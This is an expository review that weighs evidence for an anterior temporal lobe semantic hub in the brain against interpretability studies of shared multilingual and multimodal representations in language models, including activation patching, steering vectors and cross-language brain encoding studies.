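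In Bajada and colleagues' map of the temporal lobe's connections, visual and auditory areas were near the edges, and the ventral and anterior temporal lobe was in the middle. The changes between them were gradual, as the graded version of the theory predicts. This means that the ventral ATL's connections have something in common with those of every other part of the temporal lobe, but not that information is actually combined there. Because the map covered only the temporal lobe, it also can't rule out a second point of convergence in the parietal lobe.

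### Why ordinary fMRI misses the ATL

For years, many fMRI studies of meaning found little activity in the ATL, largely because MRI scanners get a weak signal from its lower part. The signal comes from hydrogen nuclei that turn in step, at a rate set by the magnetic field. The lower ATL is close to air-filled cavities in the skull, and because air and tissue affect the field differently, the field there is slightly uneven. Nuclei in different parts of a voxel therefore turn at different rates and drift out of step, so their signals cancel.

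If the turning rate varies evenly across a voxel by $\Delta f$ turns per second, and the scanner waits a time $T$ before it takes its reading, the fraction of the signal that survives is

$$S = \left|\frac{\sin(\pi\,\Delta f\,T)}{\pi\,\Delta f\,T}\right|$$

A scanner with a 3-tesla magnet makes the nuclei turn about 128 million times a second. If that rate varies by just 29 turns per second across a voxel, the fastest nuclei are a full turn ahead of the slowest after 35 milliseconds, a common wait for fMRI, and almost no signal is left. After 12 milliseconds, about 80% would be left. Researchers can't use the short wait everywhere, because the difference between oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood takes time to show up in the signal.

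In *Unveiling the dynamic interplay between the hub- and spoke-components*, Chiou and Lambon Ralph (2019) scanned 20 volunteers looking at pictures, combining readings taken at 12 and 35 milliseconds. Activity in the anterior temporal lobe (ATL) became more closely linked to regions for action when two objects belonged together, such as an iron and a shirt, and to a region for places when an object suited its background, such as a deer in a meadow. Their model of the scans suggested that the ATL and these regions influenced each other, but that the ATL's influence on them was far stronger than theirs on it.

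*Mapping Contributions of the Anterior Temporal Semantic Hub* (2025) attributes most of the earlier lack of imaging evidence for the anterior temporal lobe (ATL) to signal loss, and cites newer studies that adapted their scans to the region and found it active. Positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive tracer and doesn't have this problem, also finds activity there when people follow a story. But *Semantic retrieval during overt picture description* (2015) notes that the same PET studies found activity in the angular gyrus, part of the parietal lobe, and could not distinguish the two regions' roles. Better measurement therefore supports the ATL as a candidate hub but doesn't rule out other regions.

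Signal loss also affects how we should read the best-known map of meaning in the brain. Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016), in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, scanned seven people as they listened to more than two hours of spoken stories. The researchers described each word by how often it occurs near each of 985 common words, and fitted an encoding model to every voxel. Their atlas has 77 areas in the left hemisphere and 63 in the right that respond to particular kinds of meaning, such as social, visual or numeric concepts.

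The 140-area atlas by Huth and colleagues is good evidence that meaning involves much of the cortex, but it provides very little evidence about whether a hub in the ATL joins it together. The hub-and-spoke theory also predicts that many regions take part in understanding a story. Huth and colleagues hatched out the parts of the map where signal loss dominated, so a gap there is missing data. The listeners received only speech, so the study can't show where speech and pictures come together. Even with a perfect signal, the method detects only voxels whose overall activity depends on the topic. A voxel in the hub might be equally active for dogs and pianos, with different neurons firing for each. The regression would then have no difference to predict.

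### The rival theories

Theories with no hub rest on evidence that sensory and motor regions contribute to understanding. Binder and Desai (2011), in *The Neurobiology of Semantic Memory*, review studies in which action words activated motor regions within 150 to 200 milliseconds, probably too early for the activation to follow understanding. People with Parkinson's disease or motor neuron disease can also have particular trouble with action verbs. Binder and Desai accept this evidence but reject the conclusion that sensory and motor regions are enough on their own, because these problems tend to be subtle, unlike the loss in semantic dementia.

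Evidence from dementia itself challenges the ATL's role as the hub more directly. Snowden, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia*, studied 32 people with semantic dementia and 71 with a related disease that mainly affects behaviour. Among those with semantic dementia, scores for matching words to pictures were more closely related to shrinkage at the back of the temporal lobe than at the front. Patients with more shrinkage at the tip tended to give associations, such as "in Australia" for a kangaroo, which suggests that they knew the animal but had lost its name. "Don't know" answers were associated with shrinkage further back.

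Snowden and colleagues conclude that the ATL is not a semantic hub. Their result for word comprehension may be weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone with semantic dementia already has a badly shrunken ATL, which leaves little variation to correlate with comprehension. Shrinkage at the back could then reflect how far the disease has spread. The kangaroo errors are harder to explain away, at least if the centre of the hub is at the tip.

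The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed a position between these extremes. According to *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Effects on the Neural Substrate of Conceptual Representations* (2023), he held that the brain stores what we know about a thing as fragments of memory near the sensory and motor regions that produced them, rather than in one place, and that higher "convergence zones" help to bring the fragments back together. Later theorists disagree about whether there is one such zone at the top or several. If there are several, separate zones might handle words and non-verbal knowledge, living and non-living things, or similarity (a dog and a wolf) and association (a dog and a lead).

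Several zones would explain why some patients lose mainly one kind of knowledge. For example, a brain infection with the herpes simplex virus can damage the ATL and leave people with much poorer knowledge of living things than of man-made ones. This is a problem for the idea that ATL damage always affects every category. Pobric and colleagues reply that the infection does more damage to the inner temporal lobe than semantic dementia does, so the two groups of patients have not lost the same tissue.

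Binder and Desai propose a wider system, in which information converges gradually across much of the temporal lobe and the lower parietal lobe. These regions lie between the sensory areas and have expanded greatly in humans compared with monkeys. Binder and Desai draw on an analysis of 120 imaging studies that compared, for instance, words with made-up words. Activity appeared consistently across these regions on the left side. The analysis is impressively large, but signal loss probably led many of the studies to underestimate activity in the ATL, and activity in a region doesn't show that the region is necessary for understanding meaning.

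Jackson and colleagues argue that patients with damage outside the ATL still have the knowledge but can't reliably select what a task requires, which is a failure of semantic control. Binder and Desai instead take the effects of strokes in the temporal and parietal lobes as evidence that those regions store meaning. Much of this dispute is about whether a patient who fails a test has lost the knowledge or can't access it. Patients with semantic dementia make consistent errors, which suggests that they have lost it.

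The main evidence for a hub in the posterior middle temporal gyrus, on the side of the brain well behind the ATL, also comes from stroke patients. HCPLive's *The New Semantic Hub*, first posted on the blog Talking Brains, argues for this location. Damage there mostly impairs the understanding of meaning, and in 2011 Turken and Dronkers found that the region had widespread connections, while those of the ATL were sparser. Their finding need not contradict the diffusion study by Bajada and colleagues, which measured something different. A region can have few connections and still have a connection pattern that resembles a blend of other regions' patterns.

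Shimotake and colleagues note that strokes in the middle cerebral artery, the main source of data on language loss, typically spare the lower ATL. A map based on those patients would therefore be very unlikely to show a hub there, even if one exists.

The fusiform gyrus is less of a rival to the ATL than it seems, because its front part lies in the ventral ATL, the same area that Shimotake and colleagues stimulated. Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *White matter network underlying semantic processing*, studied 79 stroke patients whose left fusiform gyrus was intact. Patients with better remaining connections to it did better across six tests of meaning. The study helps separate the effects of damage to a hub from those of damage to its connections, which happen together in semantic dementia. But since it treated the whole gyrus as one region, it doesn't show whether the front or the back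 matters more.

### A hub that moves

These theories all put their hubs in fixed places. Farahibozorg, Henson and colleagues, in *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Temporal Lobe and Angular Gyrus*, found signs that the hub might change within half a second. They used electroencephalography and magnetoencephalography, which record the brain's electric and magnetic fields from outside the head. These methods track activity by the millisecond but locate it only roughly. The researchers compared brain activity for concrete and abstract meanings in three tasks, and the left anterior temporal lobe was the only region where it differed as early as 100 milliseconds.

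The researchers then compared models of how four candidate regions might influence one another by calculating how well the recordings supported each model. The recordings best supported models with a single hub. In the first 250 milliseconds the best-supported hub was the ATL, but by 450 milliseconds it was the angular and supramarginal gyri, two neighbouring parts of the parietal lobe.

Proponents of one permanent hub have to explain the change, and proponents of several have to explain why a single hub was the better model. Perhaps the ATL supplies a concept and the parietal regions then relate it to the context, although meaning continued to affect activity in the ATL throughout. The study also uses "hub" in a narrower sense than the patient studies do. It identifies the region through which influence seems to flow, but losing that region might not destroy knowledge.

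### What is agreed and what is disputed

Most researchers now accept that the ATL makes an important contribution to meaning, that severe damage to it on both sides is devastating, and that specialised regions also contribute. Jackson and colleagues go further and call the role of the ATL hub "now well accepted". They cite work by Binder, among others, but a theorist can accept that the ATL is a hub without thinking it is the only one.

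*Bridging Continuous and Discrete Models of the Anterior Temporal Lobe* (2026) still describes the ATL as a central hub, in the graded version of the theory. *Frontotemporal network interactions causally support rapid concreteness judgments during reading* (2026) calls a region on the underside of the temporal lobe a critical hub, but finds that electrical stimulation of frontal cortex can also disrupt judgements of meaning.

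*Valence as principal dimension of the semantic space in primary progressive aphasia* (2025) suggests that the ATL hub may bind only the concrete, sensory features of a word's meaning, while other regions handle the more abstract ones. The slowed judgements about abstract words in Shimotake and colleagues' two patients are evidence against this, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

It is also unclear whether the two ATLs share one system or the left handles words and the right handles everything else. *Unifying Divergent Conceptions in Nonfluent/Agrammatic and Semantic Primary Progressive Aphasia* (2026) explains that studies of patients haven't resolved this because the disease affects both sides after its earliest stages. Scans and TMS in healthy people favour a shared system with some specialisation.

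The role of the parietal lobe is the least settled part. *Semantic and Phonological Brain Networks in Older Adults* (2026) compares current models and finds that its role differs considerably between them. One proposed role is a second hub, for associations between things. For the comparison with language models, it is reasonably safe to assume that the brain combines different kinds of information in the anterior temporal lobe. Whether it does so only there is still open, so on present evidence, a language model that combined its inputs at more than one depth would not be clearly unlike a brain.

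## What shows that language models have a shared space for meaning?

A hub is easier to test for in a language model than in a brain, because researchers can read and overwrite any hidden state. They measure whether inputs with the same meaning produce similar hidden states. They also alter hidden states to test whether a change made with one language or type of data still works in another.

### A relative test

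Wu and colleagues put their hypothesis as an inequality. Let $w$ be a sentence, $w'$ its translation, and $u$ an unrelated sentence in the same language as the translation. If $M$ stands for the layers that turn an input into a hidden state, the hypothesis predicts

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(M(w), M(w')\big) > \mathrm{sim}\big(M(w), M(u)\big)$$

where sim is the cosine similarity. The same inequality applies to a picture, its caption and the caption of some other picture.

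The test is relative because even unrelated sentences can have a high cosine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every hidden state in a layer is the sum of a common part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, at right angles to each other. If the individual parts of two hidden states have a cosine of 0, the full states still have a cosine of 0.9. If the individual parts have a cosine of 0.5, the total rises only to 0.95. Only the difference between the two totals reflects meaning, so Wu and colleagues subtract the average score of unrelated pairs, separately for each layer.

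For the main test, the researchers ran 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations through four models. Llama-2 and Llama-3 learned mostly from English, Baichuan-2 learned mostly from Chinese, and BLOOM's training text was more balanced. Each model has 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. English-dominant models tend to switch back to English after a complete Chinese sentence, so the researchers added "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent, to the end of each sentence and took the hidden state at the end of that phrase. In all four models, translations had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences did, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. The BLOOM result is useful because this test doesn't rely on the logit lens, which may work poorly on that model.

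However, this test is fairly easy to pass. A random sentence is usually about a different topic, so a model that represented only a sentence's topic would pass. The results are also averages, so they don't show how many individual sentences satisfy the inequality.

### Meaning structures, sums, code, pictures and sounds

Wu and colleagues ran a stricter test with sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake". They paired each sentence with a formal description of its meaning, which lists Eleanor as the seller, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the thing sold. A sentence and its description will always be somewhat similar because they share many words. The researchers therefore made a control description with the names swapped, so that Evelyn sold Eleanor the cake. This changed the meaning but kept the same words and topic. Across 2,233 sentences, the hidden states were closer to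 the correct description, even when the researchers shuffled the order of its parts. But BLOOM did little better than chance, so its good result with translations could be due more to topic than to who did what to whom.

With arithmetic, the hidden state for "5+3" was close to the one for "five plus three", which is unsurprising because numerals and number words start out close together. It was also closer to the one for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value. I doubt this shows that the model represents the total, because the similarity might only reflect the rough size of the numbers. The second number always had one digit, so the first numbers in two additions with the same total differed by at most 8, while those in other pairs could differ by much more.

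Programs have no exact translations into English, so Wu and colleagues used the logit lens for code. At 6,923 commas in Python lists, the middle layers of Llama-2 gave the English word "and" a higher probability than the token that actually came next. This result is consistent with a shared space, but the experiment tested anchoring, and the inequality remains untested for code.

They compared 1,000 photographs with their captions in LLaVA and Chameleon, two models that process pictures and text. They also compared 1,000 ten-second recordings with labels such as "duck quacking" in SALMONN, a model that processes sound and text. In both tests, the representations of pictures or recordings were closer to those of the matching text than to those of other text. Neither image model was explicitly trained to give a picture and its caption similar representations, so the similarity is a by-product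 of learning to predict. When LLaVA processed an image of a single colour, that colour's name was the nearest word in its whole vocabulary for up to about 20% of image patches in the middle layers. None of the tests on pictures or sounds had a control as strict as the swapped names.

### Changing the hidden state

Similar hidden states could be a side effect of training with no influence on what a model does. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues used English words to alter hidden states while the models were processing other kinds of input. The table gives the best result across the layers or intervention strengths they tried, which makes the method look slightly more effective than it is.

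| Input | Change to the hidden state | Intended effect | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish or Chinese text | Add the difference between "Good" and "Bad" | A more positive or negative continuation | About as effective as words from the text's own language |
| A sum, such as "4=1+3" | Add the difference between "two" and "three" | "4=1+2+1" | Over 90% of 846 sums |
| A Python call, such as "range(5)" | Add the difference between "start" and "end" | "range(0, 5)" | 67% of 159 calls |
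| An image with two colours | Replace one colour with the word for a third | The model names the new colour and the untouched one | Over 80% of 48 cases |
| An animal sound | Add the difference between another animal's name and the right one | A different answer to "Is this animal a mammal?" | Probabilities shifted as intended |

The sums show how this works in detail. After "4=1+", the model would normally produce "3". To get a vector for "three", the researchers gave the model an English prefix, "Eight equals to five plus", and took the hidden state of its last token, where the model is about to produce "three". They obtained a vector for "two" in the same way. They then changed the hidden state at the plus sign of the numerical sum, at layer 25 of Llama-3 or layer 30 of Llama-2. Written so that a positive $\alpha$ pushes towards the smaller number, the change is

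$$h'_{+} = h_{+} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{two}} - h_{\text{three}})$$

If the vector only made a word more likely, we would expect the model to print "two". Instead it printed the numeral "2" and then "+1", which kept the sum correct even though nothing in the vector stood for an extra 1. The "+1" is weaker evidence than it looks, because once the model has printed the 2, its input includes "4=1+2", and an unaltered model might well complete the sum in the same way.

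The results with animal sounds are harder to explain by word association. If the recording is of a dog, the researchers can subtract the output vector for "dog" and add the one for "duck". This makes the answer "No" more likely, even though neither vector is for "yes" or "no". The model has to apply what it has learned about ducks to something that arrived as sound. In the image experiment, the researchers guarded against word association by counting a case as a success only if the model got both colours right. If inserting the word "green" simply made the model more likely to say "green", it should also disturb the answer about the other colour.

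The experiments that insert a word's output vector show that later layers can use an English word in place of a picture or sound, but not that the picture or sound was already in that form. Moving a naturally occurring hidden state from one language to another avoids this problem.

### Moving a concept between languages

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Llama 2 translated the German word for "book" into Italian in one run and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the other. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the German run into the French one, one layer at a time, and looked at which word the model predicted next.

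After copying at layers 0 to 11, the model still produced the Chinese for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16 it produced the Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 16 the Italian for "book". So at that position the model determines the output language before the concept, and the language can change while the concept stays the same. When the researchers instead copied the hidden states of the word to be translated, at one layer and all later ones, the concept changed and the language didn't, so the model produced the Chinese for "book".

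This could still work if the model had a separate route for each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the hidden states for "book" over five pairs of languages and inserted the average. Suppose that the state for concept $C$ in language $\ell_i$ is a concept part $z_C$ plus a language part $z_{\ell_i}$. Then the average over $k$ languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

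and the concept survives intact. If the concept and language were entangled, averaging should produce a muddle. In fact, the average made the correct Chinese word more likely than a state from a single pair did. The researchers found the same improvement in five other models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Averaging over different prompts in one pair of languages did not help, so the improvement wasn't simply a matter of smoothing out noise.

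Averaging is also a good test of whether two systems share coordinates. In the earlier example of two systems related by a rotation, the English vector for dog was (4, 1) and the French one was (−1, 4). Their average, (1.5, 2.5), has a cosine of 0.71 with the English vector for dog but 0.94 with the English vector for piano. When systems share only geometry, averaging their vectors for one concept can therefore give a vector closer to a different concept.

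Part of the improvement may come from removing ambiguity in the source words. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the experiment on EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained mainly on European languages, and examined individual translations by hand. The French "avocat" means both "avocado" and "lawyer". Without patching, the model sometimes chose "avocado", whereas patching in the average over other languages gave the expected "attorney". Few languages share that ambiguity, so averaging removes it. This raises the score without making the model better at translation. It still requires a shared representation, but it makes the rise in accuracy less impressive.

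Körner and colleagues also tested EuroLLM at 26 stages of its training. At most stages and for most pairs of languages, inserting a concept averaged over other languages worked at least as well as ordinary translation. They conclude that the shared space appears early and then gets more precise, rather than forming only after the model has built separate concepts for each language.

### Concept features in several languages

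Researchers can also look for the components of a hidden state that languages share. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. Many of these features respond to a recognisable idea, such as smallness.

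The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for "small" and for opposites led to features for "large", while other features tracked the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. The researchers could also change only the language.

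The researchers grouped 27 features as multilingual, and 20 of these were active in all three languages. Only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams. Switching from opposites to synonyms also required an intervention six times as strong as the features' normal activity. The languages therefore do share a mechanism, but only partly. This is also a favourable case, because Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

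To look beyond single examples, they compared the features active in paragraphs with those active in their translations:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of active features in the two languages. If each set has 100 features and 50 are in both, the overlap is 50/150, or about 0.33. The overlap between translations, relative to that between unrelated paragraphs, was highest in the middle layers and much lower near the input and output. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

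Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 20% to 90% of the text. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages, from 0 if it was active in only one to 1 if it was equally active in all. In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end, whatever the mixture. A model trained without any English had the same pattern, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. A shared space therefore doesn't need English, although it may lean towards a dominant language when there is one.

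These counts are weaker evidence than the interventions, since a feature could be active in five languages and have a different effect in each. This seems to happen often. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, cite an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, in which most features that recurred across languages did not keep the same effect from one language to another.

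### How exact is the match?

Most of the experiments above take a vector from one language and use it in another without rotating or otherwise adjusting it. If the languages shared only geometry, a vector from English would generally point in the wrong direction in Chinese. By contrast, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes moving the hidden state for a country's name from an English model to a separately trained model of another language, passing it through a projection at every layer.

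Language models also seem to represent negation in roughly the same way across languages. Nguyen and colleagues took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they contained "not" or its equivalent, and averaged the difference between their hidden states. This gave them a direction for negation in each of four languages. When they added the English direction to a model's hidden states as it translated a sentence into or out of English, 48% to 100% of translations gained a negation, depending on the model and language. Subtracting the direction removed the negation in 77% to 99% of translations. Random directions typically had no effect. In three of the models, the English direction also worked well for Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which the researchers had not used to find it. Negation is a useful test because languages mark it in very different ways and most of the other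 evidence concerns nouns and adjectives.

Yet the negation directions of different languages had cosines of only 0.48 to 0.82. Squaring a cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, here 23% to 67%. That is far more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions, but a good deal of each direction is specific to its language. A vector can have the right effect without matching exactly, so the success rate can be high even when the directions match only loosely.

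Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, tested single concepts both with and without a rotation. They represented the same 4,397 concepts in seven languages and checked whether each one's nearest English neighbour was its translation. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this was true of 59% of French concepts with no adjustment. They then used 3,000 concepts to find the best rotation $W$ from another language's points $X$ to the English points $Y$,

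$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W} \|WX - Y\|$$

and tested it on the remaining 1,397. How much a rotation helps indicates how much geometry two languages share beyond their coordinates. It helped little when the researchers gave the models only the concept's name, and usually much more when they asked for a one-word summary of the concept. The way researchers extract a hidden state can therefore change how shared the space appears.

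### Weak languages, rare words and small models

The match with English is much worse for some languages. Even after the rotation, Llama 2 matched only about 2% of Thai concepts and between 14% and 21% of Basque and Finnish ones. Aya 101, a model built to cover many languages, matched roughly 30% of Thai concepts, so the poor match is partly due to the training text. In EuroLLM, inserting a concept improved translation into English most, Chinese less and Russian least, which is also the order of the languages by amount of training text.

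Abstract words matched better than physical ones in all four families of models that Peng and Søgaard tested, even though nobody can point to something like happiness. In Llama 2, the nearest neighbour was correct for 63% of abstract French concepts and 50% of physical ones. They suspect that frequency explains this, because their abstract words appear on average over three times as often in the English Wikipedia. Consistent with this, Körner and colleagues found that inserting a concept often failed for rare words, and that for the rarest French and Spanish words it did worse than ordinary translation. Familiarity seems to matter in models as it does in patients with semantic dementia, though in models it affects how well the shared space forms rather than how well it survives damage.

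In Harrasse and colleagues' four-layer models, every layer was about equally multilingual, with no rise and fall. They suggest that the pattern appears only in models above a certain size. But the small models had also learned from simple children's stories instead of web text, which could explain the difference. The tests also cover a narrow range of meanings. Dumas and colleagues used simple concepts that are easy to picture, and note that they did not test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no ready equivalent in other languages.

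### A shared space is not yet a shared store

A model computes a hidden state for one input and then discards it. Its lasting knowledge is in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. One set of weights could hold what the model learned about Paris from English text, and another set what it learned from Chinese text, and both sets could produce results in the same coordinates. Every similarity test above would then come out the same as if one set held both, and so would many of the interventions, because they change a result after the model has retrieved it.

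The available evidence suggests that models' knowledge of facts is partly shared across languages and partly specific to each. Dumas and colleagues cite work by Fierro and others in which models recalled facts in a way that was largely, but not entirely, independent of the language. Harrasse and colleagues found questions that their models answered correctly in English but wrongly in other languages, despite the shared middle layers. They trace these failures partly to weak features near the output, and partly to Arabic words that reach the model in small fragments, which the early layers have to reassemble. The failures don't show whether a fact is stored once or separately for each language, since a person can also know a fact but be unable to find the word for it in a second language. To find out, researchers would have to remove or alter the knowledge itself and see whether it changes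 in every language.

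## Do the brains of people who hear different languages share a code for meaning?

A language model processes English and Chinese with the same units, so researchers can compare its hidden states number by number. To study people, they must either play one story to groups of native speakers, each in its own language, or test bilingual people in both of their languages. An English speaker and a Chinese speaker are rather like two separately trained models, which may end up with the same geometry but would not be expected to share coordinates. A bilingual person is more like a single multilingual model, so the bilingual studies are the fairer comparison with the experiments of Wu and colleagues.

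### One story, several groups of listeners

In 2012 Honey and colleagues scanned English and Russian speakers as they listened to a real-life story in Russian or in English translation. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main comparisons. When both groups heard the Russian version, which the English speakers couldn't understand, their brain activity rose and fell together only in the auditory cortex. When each group heard its own language, the sounds differed, but activity matched in temporal, frontal and medial parietal regions. The match across languages was almost as close as the match among speakers of one language.

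Honey and colleagues compared the two groups' brain activity directly, moment by moment, without modeling what the words meant. A region that tracked only how tense the story was, or how closely people were listening, would have matched across languages as well as a region that represented the story's content.

Zada and colleagues tried to get closer to meaning with encoding models. They used the Little Prince corpus, a set of brain scans that Li and colleagues made public in 2022. The scans are of 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers, each listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in their native language. Each version lasts just over an hour and a half and has nine sections that begin and end at the same points in the plot. Zada and colleagues matched the three texts sentence by sentence, getting 1,649 sentences with the same meaning in each language.

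For an English listener, the researchers ran the English text through an English-only version of BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words. They fitted weights from BERT's hidden states to that listener's brain activity on eight sections of the book, and used the weights to predict activity during the ninth. They then compared the prediction for each sentence with the average activity in the same part of the brain when Chinese and French listeners heard the sentence in translation. Although no Chinese or French text went into the predictions, they matched the activity of these listeners across much of the temporal, frontal and parietal cortex. Scores were slightly lower than within a language, and the drop was reliable in the early auditory cortex and the superior temporal gyrus, where the sounds of a particular language matter most.

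The map of scores within languages and the map of scores across languages correlated at 0.974, which means that the places the models predicted well in one language were also those they predicted well in the others. The two maps would correlate at 1 even if every score across languages were half the score within languages, so the correlation doesn't measure how much the scores dropped across languages. Some parts of the brain also give a cleaner signal than others, which would raise the scores on both maps in the same places, whatever those places represent.

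The shared story could explain some of this similarity. Zada and colleagues removed the effects of speech rate, loudness, sudden sounds and head movement from the brain activity before they tested the predictions. They also tested each model on a section it had not seen, so it couldn't succeed by memorising how people respond to particular scenes. But the sections of one book have a lot in common. Dialogue alternates with narration, the same characters return, and some scenes are sad. A model that had learned only how brains respond to sad scenes would do fairly well on the unseen section in all three languages. Zada and colleagues also caution that the three versions may differ less than the languages usually do, because the book is for children and young adults and professional translators worked to preserve its meaning.

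They also had an AI model translate the English text into 55 more languages, and ran all the versions through a multilingual BERT. They fitted each listener's encoding model with hidden states from that person's native language, then tested it on hidden states from another language. Predictions were better when the new language's hidden states were closer to the native ones, with a correlation of 0.869 for English listeners and 0.786 for French ones. This is close to a mathematical necessity, since the same weights applied to similar numbers give similar predictions, so it is better evidence about how BERT arranges languages than about how brains do.

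If predictions worked only because people heard the same story, they should fail when the stories differ. de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages*. They used existing brain recordings of people who had listened to a short passage in their native language, which was one of 12. They fitted encoding models on 11 of the languages, using hidden states from 20 multilingual models, and predicted brain activity in the twelfth. The predictions were better than chance, even between unrelated language families.

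De Varda and colleagues then scanned speakers of nine more languages, and predicted their brain activity with encoding models fitted to older recordings of English speakers. Some of the English speakers had read sentences and others had listened to stories, so the two groups received different texts in different languages, and in some cases one group read while the other listened. The encoding models still predicted the new speakers' activity. Word length and word frequency didn't account for the result, and the researchers found no sign that similar grammar or similar sounds did. Transfer worked best with the language models that put translations closest together.

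This rules out the shared story as an explanation, but de Varda and colleagues averaged activity over the whole left-hemisphere language network, and over participants, before fitting any model. Each language therefore contributed a single number per moment. The result shows that content that activates the network more strongly in English also does so in other languages. It can't show whether "dog" and its translation produce the same pattern of activity, and much simpler things than meaning, such as how demanding a sentence is, could raise or lower activity across the whole network.

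### A map of shared geometry

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked at patterns instead, in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*. From each section of *The Little Prince* they picked 24 evenly spaced sentences and estimated the pattern of brain activity that each one produced. They measured how different the patterns were for every pair of sentences, 276 pairs per section, and averaged the resulting tables of distances over the speakers of each language. Then they moved a small window across the cortex and asked, at each point $v$, how well the tables for two languages agreed. Their measure of shared geometry is the average over the three pairs of languages:

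$$g(v) = \frac{R_{\text{CN,EN}}(v) + R_{\text{CN,FR}}(v) + R_{\text{EN,FR}}(v)}{3}$$

Here $R_{\text{CN,EN}}(v)$ is the correlation between the Chinese and English distances at that point, and the other terms are the same correlation for the other language pairs. This is representational similarity analysis, so it tests for shared geometry, not shared coordinates.

Agreement was lowest in regions for sensation and movement and rose towards association cortex, the regions that combine information from several sources. The principal functional gradient, a standard map of the cortex, runs between the same two extremes. Across 400 patches of cortex, Guo and colleagues' measure correlated with this gradient at 0.80, and the relationship held after they accounted for some patches giving more reliable recordings than others. But the two maps differ at the top. The patches with the highest shared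 geometry are ones that earlier studies link with hearing, speech and language, while the top of the gradient is associated with thinking about oneself and other people.

A story can produce similar distances between brain patterns across languages even if the brains don't share a code for meaning. Brain signals drift slowly, so patterns recorded close together in time tend to be alike, and the 24 sentences came at about the same points in every version. To test whether this explained the match, Guo and colleagues scrambled the recordings in a way that kept their slow fluctuations, and the real data agreed better than the scrambled data. The effect of mood is harder to remove. They found that the change in brain activity from calm sentences to exciting ones pointed in a similar direction in all three languages, as did the changes from abstract to concrete and from non-social to social. Concreteness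 is plainly part of meaning, but the similarity for excitement might reflect either meaning or just the effect of an exciting scene on anyone who follows it.

Their best answer to the problem is a decoder, which does the reverse of an encoding model by predicting a language model's hidden states from brain activity. They trained it on the Chinese listeners to *The Little Prince*, then applied it to 97 native French speakers who had heard 12 short passages of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 79 of whom had also heard passages in English. Although the book, the people and the language had all changed, the decoder was better than an untrained network at identifying which passage a person was hearing, in both French and English. But picking one passage out of 12 is a coarse test, and a decoder that recovered only the rough topic could pass it.

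Guo and colleagues analysed 227 people, but their map of shared geometry, including the figure of 0.80, rests entirely on the same 112 *Little Prince* listeners that Zada and colleagues studied. The other recordings come from the *Alice* listeners, 12 people who heard news in Mandarin, and six bilinguals from another project. Agreement between the two studies therefore confirms that the result doesn't depend on the method, but it can't rule out a quirk of the book or the recordings. The *Alice* test and de Varda and colleagues' work are the real replications.

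### Two languages in one person

Comparing a French speaker's brain with a Chinese speaker's mixes up differences between languages with differences between people. Correia and colleagues avoided this problem in *Brain-based translation* (2014) by scanning bilinguals as they listened to the names of four animals in Dutch and English, such as "paard" and "horse", each spoken by three people. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort patterns, to tell from the scans which animal's name a person was hearing in one language, then tested it on the other.

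The classifier had no plot to use. The listeners judged whether each word named something animate, and since all four words did, their answers couldn't reveal which animal they had heard named. However, a classifier could use silent translation. A Dutch speaker who hears "horse" may think of the word "paard", which would make the brain activity resemble the response to "paard". Four animals are also a very small sample of meaning.

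The classifier succeeded in the left ATL, and the paper's full title credits that region. But it also succeeded in several other regions, and the researchers refer to "hub" regions in the plural. An earlier study by Buchweitz and others, in which bilinguals read words silently, found a rather different set of regions. *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations* lists both sets.

| Region | Correia and others, listening | Buchweitz and others, reading |
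|---|---|---|
| Anterior temporal lobe | both sides | – |
| Rear of the superior temporal lobe | right | left |
| Lower parietal lobe | left | left |
| Postcentral gyrus (touch) | left | yes |
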